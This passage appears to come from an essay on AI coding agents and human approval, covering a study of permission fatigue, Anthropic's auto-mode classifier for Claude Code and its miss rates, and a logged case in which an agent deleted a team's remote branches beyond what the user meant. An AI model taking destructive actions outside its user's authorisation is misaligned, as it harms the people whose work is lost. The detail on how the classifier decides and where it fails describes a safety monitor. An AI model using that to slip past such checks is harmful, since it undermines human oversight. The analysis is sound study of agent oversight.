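Many users also avoided the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

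People can approve almost every request and still be paying attention. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

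The rates measured in this study can be put into the off-switch example in which an action gains 10 with probability 90% and loses 50 with probability 10%. Acting without asking is worth 4, and asking a perfect reviewer is worth 9. If the reviewer rejects 3% of good actions and approves 86.4% of bad ones, asking is worth

9 × 0.97 − 5 × 0.864 = 4.4.

The reviewer therefore adds 0.4 instead of 5. If the reviewer approves 95% of bad actions, as the testers did late in a session, asking is worth slightly less than 4. The agent would then do better to act without asking, even if the request took no time. Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary coding than in this example, so such a reviewer is even less useful there.

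The testers may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work, because the project wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. This doesn't explain as well why refusals fell as sessions went on, since the project belonged to someone else from the start. The fall fits the earlier worry that a supervisor who has answered dozens of harmless questions will stop reading them.

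Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Part of the difference is probably that programmers can reasonably disagree about a plan but have little reason to refuse a harmless command. But a plan also gives the user a real choice, and Claude presents it once, before the work begins.

### Letting a classifier decide what people see

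Anthropic responded by changing what triggers a request. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, a separate language model acts as a classifier, a program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. Anthropic's engineers describe three levels of checking:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do any that the user's own narrow rules allow.
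2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

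The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The engineers had collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%, or about nine.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task before interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to go back to the user. If nobody is available to ask, the software ends the session. Friday's builders, by contrast, had it act by default when nobody replied. Ending the session avoids making the agent guess but may waste a night's work, so it suits tasks that someone can safely resume in the morning.

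The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Like the constraints in Electric Elves, this rule applies whatever the result of the rest of the calculation.

In the test with paid professionals, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so they may have used each for different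 work.

All these figures come from the company that sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He would like more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. He also prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

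Anthropic's engineers don't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It suits people who would otherwise turn off the checks or approve every command, but someone who reads each command closely may lose protection by using it.

### The deleted branches

Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared work. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Local branches are on a programmer's own computer, while remote branches are on a server that the team shares. In the version that Anthropic's engineers adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches and deleted those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The short account gives neither a date nor the number of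 branches lost, but it is detailed enough to compare the triggers.

A novelty detector would probably not have flagged the request, because programmers routinely delete old branches and a coding agent will have seen many such requests in training. The agent misjudged the scope of a familiar job.

A value-of-information rule could have worked if the agent had considered both meanings. Suppose that deleting branches somebody needs does 500 units of harm, asking does 2, and the clean-up does more than 2 units of good. The agent should then ask if there is more than a 0.4% chance that the user wants to keep the remote branches. With a request this vague, the chance was surely much higher. But an agent that had settled on one meaning might have put that chance close to zero and gone ahead.

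A rule to ask before irreversible actions would have stopped the agent, provided the rule applied to the specific command and not to the whole tool, which also runs harmless searches. Whether the command counted as irreversible would also have depended on whether a colleague still had copies of the branches.

If the agent had asked permission before every command, it would certainly have asked before this one, but the user might not have refused. Most testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous, and this command resembled what the user had asked for. Late in a long session, the user might well have approved it from habit.

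Auto mode checks whether the user authorised the specific action, which is closest to the informed abstention that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose. Anthropic's engineers say it would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. But in most of the missed cases they examined, the classifier had identified the danger and wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's request. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

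The wording of the question matters as well. If an agent asks the user to approve a deletion command, the user has to read code and notice which branches it affects. The agent could instead ask about the choice it misunderstood: "Should I delete only the branches on your computer, or also the ones your team shares?" The user could answer that in a few seconds.
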